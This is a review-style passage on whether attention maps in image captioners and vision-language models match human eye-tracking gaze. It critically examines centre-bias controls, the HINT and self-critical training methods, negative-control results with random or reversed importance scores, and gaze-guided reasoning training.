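Each of the four models has an image encoder and a decoder that writes the caption. The encoder is either a convolutional network (ResNet-101) or a transformer (ViT-B/16), and the decoder is either an LSTM with soft attention, as in the 2015 captioner of Xu and colleagues, or a four-layer transformer. The researchers trained all four models on the same captions with the same settings. Every model attends to a 14 × 14 grid of image features, so the study can't show what a model without attention would do.

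An eye tracker recorded where 49 students looked in 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. Twenty-two of the students described the scene. The other 27 picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models learned this social task from 3,299 captions written by a separate group of people.

Christian and colleagues averaged each model's attention over all the words of its caption and computed the rank correlation with each participant's gaze map. They divided the result by the average correlation between two participants, which they call the human upper bound. Models with an LSTM decoder reached 81% to 89% of this bound, and models with a transformer decoder reached 47% to 74%. The encoder mattered less, though the convolutional one always did better. The transformer decoders scored lower even though the method favored them, since the researchers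 used whichever of their 32 attention heads best matched human gaze, while an LSTM decoder has only one attention map.

These percentages make the models look closer to people than they are. Two participants' maps correlated at only 0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the description task, probably because one person's eyes land on few places in a single viewing. If each person's map is a shared pattern plus individual variation, and two people's maps correlate at $\rho$, then a model that predicted the shared pattern perfectly would correlate at $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each person's map. That is about 0.52 in the social task and 0.50 in the description task, or about twice the "upper bound". The best of the four models reached 0.241 and 0.222, less than half the correlation of a perfect model.

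The LSTM decoders' maps are also almost completely flat, which rank correlation doesn't show. Christian and colleagues used each map's entropy to calculate how many of the 196 patches it effectively covers. People's gaze covered about 18 patches in the social task and 26 in the description task. The transformer decoders' attention covered 91 to 148, and the LSTM decoders' about 195.

Most of the maps for single words are probably flat, like their average over the caption. Averaging flattens a map somewhat, but sharp maps would produce an average this even only if they covered the image with almost no gaps or overlaps. When its weights are nearly equal, soft attention outputs nearly the plain average of the image features. The models whose maps best match human gaze therefore seem to do very little selection with their attention layer.

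### What remains without the centre

The researchers averaged the participants' gaze over 199 of the photographs and used this map, the centre prior, to predict gaze on the remaining one. Although the map contains no information about that photograph, it did about as well as the models. It reached 74% of the upper bound in the social task and 94% in the description task, where it beat all four models.

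They therefore computed partial correlations that control for the centre prior, and recalculated the upper bound the same way. The table gives percentages of the upper bound. The raw figures for the transformer decoders differ from those above by at most about a point, because they come from a slightly different calculation.

| Map | Social, raw | Description, raw | Social, centre removed | Description, centre removed |
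|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 74 | 61 | 54 | 48 |
| Transformer encoder, transformer decoder | 57 | 48 | 52 | 36 |
| Centre prior | 74 | 94 | −2 | −3 |
| Edge energy | 67 | 80 | 53 | 66 |
| Outlines of people | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
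| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |

All four models still agree with human gaze to some extent, so they are responding to the particular photograph. The LSTM decoders still agree most, although in the description task their lead is no longer statistically reliable with a convolutional encoder. But edge energy, which only measures how sharply brightness changes within a patch, now matches human gaze better than all four models in the description task. The comparison somewhat favours edge energy, because the researchers blurred its maps by whatever amount worked best and left the models' maps unblurred. Even so, much of the captioners' agreement with human gaze could come from a shared preference for the middle of the picture and for detailed areas.

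Removing the centre also changes the comparison with much larger VLMs. Christian and colleagues call their best model, which has about 63 million parameters, comparable to Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. It matches Molmo on raw scores, but without the centre Molmo is clearly ahead, most of all in the description task (89% against 54%). Qwen3.5 scores lower than the small model either way, but its maps have only 8 × 8 cells and leave out its recurrent layers. For both VLMs, the researchers again used the head that best matched gaze, out of 784 heads in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. So at least one Molmo head follows human gaze fairly well, but the model's captions may not depend much on that head.

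The researchers also used the maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs in a scanner. This time the encoder affected how accurate the predictions were, and the decoder had no overall effect. The maps predicted activity in the parietal cortex less well than in the visual areas the researchers examined, although neuroscientists often associate the parietal cortex with directing attention. The participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of each photograph and say whether they had seen it before, so the result may not apply to people who look around freely to describe something.

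### When the goal changes

People look at different places in the social and description tasks. Their average gaze maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.658, compared with 0.745 and 0.767 for the LSTM decoders' maps and about 0.35 for the transformer decoders' maps. Christian and colleagues conclude that LSTM attention adapts less to the task than human attention does.

But part of the difference between the two human maps is noise, because each is an average over only 22 or 27 people. Given how well individuals agree, two such averages would correlate at about 0.89 even if the task made no difference. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.658 by 0.89 to correct for this noise gives roughly 0.74. The LSTM maps may therefore change about as much as people's gaze does, and the transformer maps may change much more.

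A map can also change a lot without changing in the same way as people's gaze. These models receive no instruction naming the task. Each model's two maps come from before and after training on the social captions, so they may differ for reasons that have little to do with the task.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the maps change with the task as people's gaze does, using two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B. Ten people had searched each of 4,887 photographs for a particular object, and another ten had viewed the same photographs to prepare for a memory test. The models received instructions similar to those given to the people.

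The main maps in this study come from the models' answers, not from their attention weights. Zhang asked each model to list the places it would look at, as coordinates, and collected 20 answers per photograph. The first five points of every answer, blurred together, made the map. The search prompt told the model to point to the object if it was clearly visible and otherwise to list every place it would examine. The table gives the average Pearson correlations with human gaze:

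| Photographs | Model's instruction | Qwen, search gaze | Qwen, free-viewing gaze | Gemma, search gaze | Gemma, free-viewing gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | Search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| | View freely | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Object absent | Search | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| | View freely | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Each map agrees better with the gaze of people who had the same goal. The largest gaps, such as Gemma's correlations of 0.70 against 0.16, are the easiest to explain. When a photograph contains a stop sign, people searching for one look at it and the prompt tells the model to point at it, so the correlation mostly shows that both found the sign.

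Zhang treats the photographs without the object as the stricter test. The gap is smaller there, at 0.40 against 0.22 for Gemma, but a model can achieve it only by judging where something like a bottle would probably be. Qwen's written reasoning fits this, as it often starts with the conclusion that there is no bottle and then lists plausible places for one. People have to look at those places to find out whether there is a bottle, which may be why the order of the models' points was almost unrelated to the order in which people looked when searching.

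To isolate the effect of the goal, Zhang subtracted each free-viewing map from the search map for the same photograph and correlated the model's difference with the human one. On photographs without the object being searched for, the correlation was 0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma. The subtraction fully cancels a preference for the centre only if that preference is the same under both goals. But the models favour the centre only in free viewing, and people favour it somewhat less when they search. Both differences will therefore tend to be low in the middle of the picture, which would produce some correlation by itself. Correlating the model's difference with the human difference from another photograph would show how much.

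Maps made from the same models' attention weights match gaze less closely. On photographs without the object, Qwen's search maps correlated at 0.21 with search gaze and 0.15 with free viewing, and Gemma's at 0.15 and 0.03. Even these gaps are hard to interpret, because the search and free-viewing maps came from different words and layers and would probably differ whatever the model's goal. Zhang took the search map from the word that names the object and the free-viewing map from the word "remember", and for each chose the layer that best matched human gaze on 54 other photographs.

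VLMs can thus predict well where a person with a given goal would look, but they may rely on quite different regions when they answer an ordinary question about the same photograph.

### Training on human attention maps

If models rely on the wrong regions, one remedy is to train them on human attention maps. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues tried this in *Taking a HINT* (2019) on UpDown, a VQA model with soft attention over boxes from an object detector. They had maps for about 6% of the VQA data, from Das and colleagues' sharpening experiment.

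They tested the result on VQA-CP, a rearranged version of the VQA benchmark in which the common answers differ between training and test. The usual answer to questions that begin "What sport" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that guesses from the wording does badly. UpDown scored 39.49% on VQA-CP and 62.85% on the ordinary benchmark.

Training the attention weights to rank the boxes as people did made no difference to accuracy on VQA-CP (39.37%). Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention need not use the boxes it selects. To check this, they masked the boxes one at a time and found that the effect on the answer's score had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, but 0.48 with gradients.

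Their method, HINT, therefore trains the gradients. The importance $\alpha^r$ of box $r$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features, summed over all the features. The method finds every pair of boxes that the gradients rank in the opposite order to the human map and adds up the differences:

$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)} \left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

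$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Here people considered $r$ more important than $r'$, but the model's gradient is larger for $r'$. If $r$ is the racket, with a gradient of 0.2, and $r'$ is the crowd behind it, with a gradient of 0.5, this pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Training can reduce this amount by raising the racket's gradient or lowering the crowd's.

HINT raised accuracy to 46.73% on VQA-CP and to 63.38% on the ordinary benchmark. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the model is now "right for the right reasons", but their own measurement gives little support for this. On VQA-CP, the rank correlation between the gradients and the human maps rose from 0.007 to 0.06. By the rough conversion used earlier for Grad-CAM, the trained model ranks two boxes in the same order as people do about 52% of the time. It would be surprising if such a small change in what the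 model relies on raised accuracy by seven points.

A model can also reduce the first term of the loss by shrinking all the gradients towards zero, whatever the human maps contain. A model that ignored the image completely would make this term zero, and only the task loss discourages that. Accuracy depends heavily on the balance between the two terms, which $\lambda$ sets. In the first version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues list VQA-CP accuracies of 42.0%, 47.7%, 40.0% and 40.1% for $\lambda$ = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The 47.7% is also their test result, so they may have chosen $\lambda$ by its score on the test questions.

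In captioning, HINT had a larger effect on the gradients but hardly any on the captions. The researchers used COCO's object outlines in place of human attention. The rank correlation between gradients and outlines rose from 0.008 to 0.17, while the CIDEr score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a test with unfamiliar combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard test. Crowd workers who compared the two models' maps found the HINT model's more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the original's in 33.1%. This is a reason not to judge a model by how sensible its maps look, since the captions did not get much better.

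#### Penalising wrong answers too

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, a man is eating a banana, and the model answers "hot dog" because that answer is more common in the training data. The banana's box supports "banana" most strongly, but it also supports "hot dog". Training the model to rely more on the banana's box wouldn't necessarily fix the error.

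Their method therefore finds the important box $v^*$ that most influences the correct answer $a^*$, and considers up to five wrong answers that the model prefers. If $S(a, v)$ is the gradient of answer $a$'s probability with respect to box $v$, summed over its features, the added penalty is

$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\big)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small for wrong answers that mean nearly the same as the right one, such as "cattle" for "cow". Minimising the penalty makes the banana in the image contribute more to the answer "banana" than to "hot dog".

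On VQA-CP, the method reached 49.1% with the human sharpening maps, 49.5% with important objects taken from people's written explanations, and 48.5% with objects found by looking for the nouns in the question and answer. The last figure should have raised some doubt about how much the human maps contributed, since leaving out human attention lowered the score by less than a point.

### The same gains from the wrong regions

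Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the control that both papers lacked. They trained with HINT and with Wu and Mooney's method again, but replaced the human importance scores with wrong ones. In one version they reversed them, so that the least important regions became the most important. In two others they used random numbers, either fixed or drawn anew in every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracies over five runs, and rank correlations with the human maps for HINT:

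| Importance scores used in training | HINT, VQA-CP (%) | Wu and Mooney's method, VQA-CP (%) | HINT, ordinary VQA (%) | HINT, rank correlation on VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original UpDown) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 0.011 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 0.102 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | −0.005 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 0.051 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 0.057 |

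Training models to look at the wrong regions helped on VQA-CP as much as training them to look at the right ones. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. Models trained with HINT on human scores and on wrong scores were both right or both wrong on about 90% to 92% of questions.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that both methods work by weakening the model's tendency to give answers that were common in training. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. Almost all the gain on the test came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with the human maps and to 67.2% with the reversed ones. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a model can improve its score just by answering "no" less often. Accuracy on questions that need a number rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%, although finding the right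 regions should help most with counting.

They tested this explanation by dropping the maps and adding a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data raised VQA-CP accuracy to 48.9%. An accuracy gain on VQA-CP therefore isn't evidence that a model has learned to look at the right places.

The human maps had some effect on what the model relies on. With these maps, HINT had the highest rank correlation and the highest share of correct answers for which the most influential box was among the three that people considered most relevant. That share was only 29.8%, though choosing one of the 36 boxes at random would give about 8%. Random scores also raised the rank correlation, to just over 0.05, so roughly half of the small improvement seems to need no human data. The 0.06 in the HINT paper is about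 the same as random scores produced here, though the two experiments used somewhat different settings.

When Shrestha and colleagues trained only on the questions that have maps, every version lowered accuracy on the ordinary benchmark. The small gain in the HINT paper came from training on all the questions. HINT lowered accuracy by one to two points less with human scores than with wrong ones, which might be a benefit of looking at the right regions. But Wu and Mooney's method did as well with random scores (61.4% and 61.5%) as with human ones (61.3%).

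Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend this kind of training, arguing that the tests were unfair because the image features often don't contain the information a question needs. If an object detector has mistaken a banana for something else, training the model to rely on that box can't help it answer. They report that the methods are much more effective when the features contain the needed information. The 2020 result could partly reflect poor detectors, but that result still explains the 2019 gains, which came from the same flawed features.

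### Gaze as guidance for a VLM's reasoning

Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before answering, and some add coordinates to show which part of the image each step refers to. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, used human gaze to teach a model where those coordinates should go. They tracked people's eyes in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded pictures. The participants could zoom in and mark places they had already checked.

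A large VLM, Qwen3.5-122B, then received the image, the question and the list of places a person had looked at, and wrote a chain of reasoning with a point for each step. The researchers discarded chains with wrong answers or contradictions and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the rest. They varied how closely the large model had to follow the gaze:

- In one version, it had to write a step for every place the person looked at.
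- In another, it could leave places out but not add any.
- In the version they recommend, GGR, it could do both, so the gaze served only as a list of suggestions.

They also ran the control that the 2019 studies omitted. They trained one model on chains that the large VLM wrote without gaze data, and another on chains based on gaze recorded for a different question and image. They then trained most of the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no gaze data.

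The researchers measured alignment in bits per fixation. A score of 1 means that a map built from the model's points gives the places where people looked, on a geometric average, twice the probability that a uniform map does, and each additional bit doubles that ratio. Using one half of the participants to predict where the other half looked gives a score of 1.97.

| Chains used in training | Accuracy (%) | Alignment (bits) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | Alignment after reinforcement learning (bits) |
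|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 0.46 | | |
| Written without gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Every fixation, from the wrong trial | 55.8 | 0.01 | | |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Some fixations, nothing added | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions (GGR) | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

When the large model had to explain every fixation, real gaze gave the same accuracy as gaze from the wrong trial. This resembles the result of Shrestha and colleagues. Here, though, alignment fell to almost nothing with the wrong gaze, so the real gaze did teach the model where people look, but this didn't help it answer.

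The near-zero score also suggests that centre bias contributes little here. Gaze from the wrong trial still shows where people generally look, yet a model trained on it barely predicted where they looked in a particular image.

GGR improves accuracy over the original model by 9.8 points before reinforcement learning, but 8.7 of those points come from learning to imitate the larger VLM, which works without gaze. The remaining 1.1 points disappear after reinforcement learning, when both models score 68.8%. The training that followed people most closely, which combined raw gaze with what participants said aloud while solving the problem, did the most harm, lowering accuracy to 50.2%, below the original model.

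Reinforcement learning also brought the model's points closer to human gaze, even though it used no gaze data. For the model that never learned from gaze, alignment rose by 0.28 bits, about twice the 0.13-bit gap between that model and GGR before reinforcement learning. To get better at answering these questions, a model apparently has to mention more of the places people look at. In this study, looking where people look seems to be partly a result of doing the task well, which would also explain why imitating human gaze adds so little accuracy.

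Training with gaze did improve the quality of the points. After reinforcement learning, 84.1% of GGR's points were on or near the thing the text described, compared with 79.8% for the model trained without gaze. Another VLM judged the points, and it agreed with two human raters on 87% to 90% of a smaller sample. GGR also explored more of the image before settling on an answer, while the other model tended to answer early and then do more checking.

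Sarch and colleagues didn't test GGR with gaze from the wrong trial, so the better points may not come from the gaze itself. Any list of candidate places might prompt the large VLM to examine more of the image when it writes its chains. The large VLM could ignore unhelpful places, so wrong gaze would probably do less harm in GGR than it did when every fixation needed a step.

More accurate points would make a model's reasoning easier for people to check, which is valuable even if its answers don't improve. But the model writes the points as part of its text, and it can put a correct point beside a claim that played no part in its answer. Covering the area around each point and asking the question again would show how often that happens.
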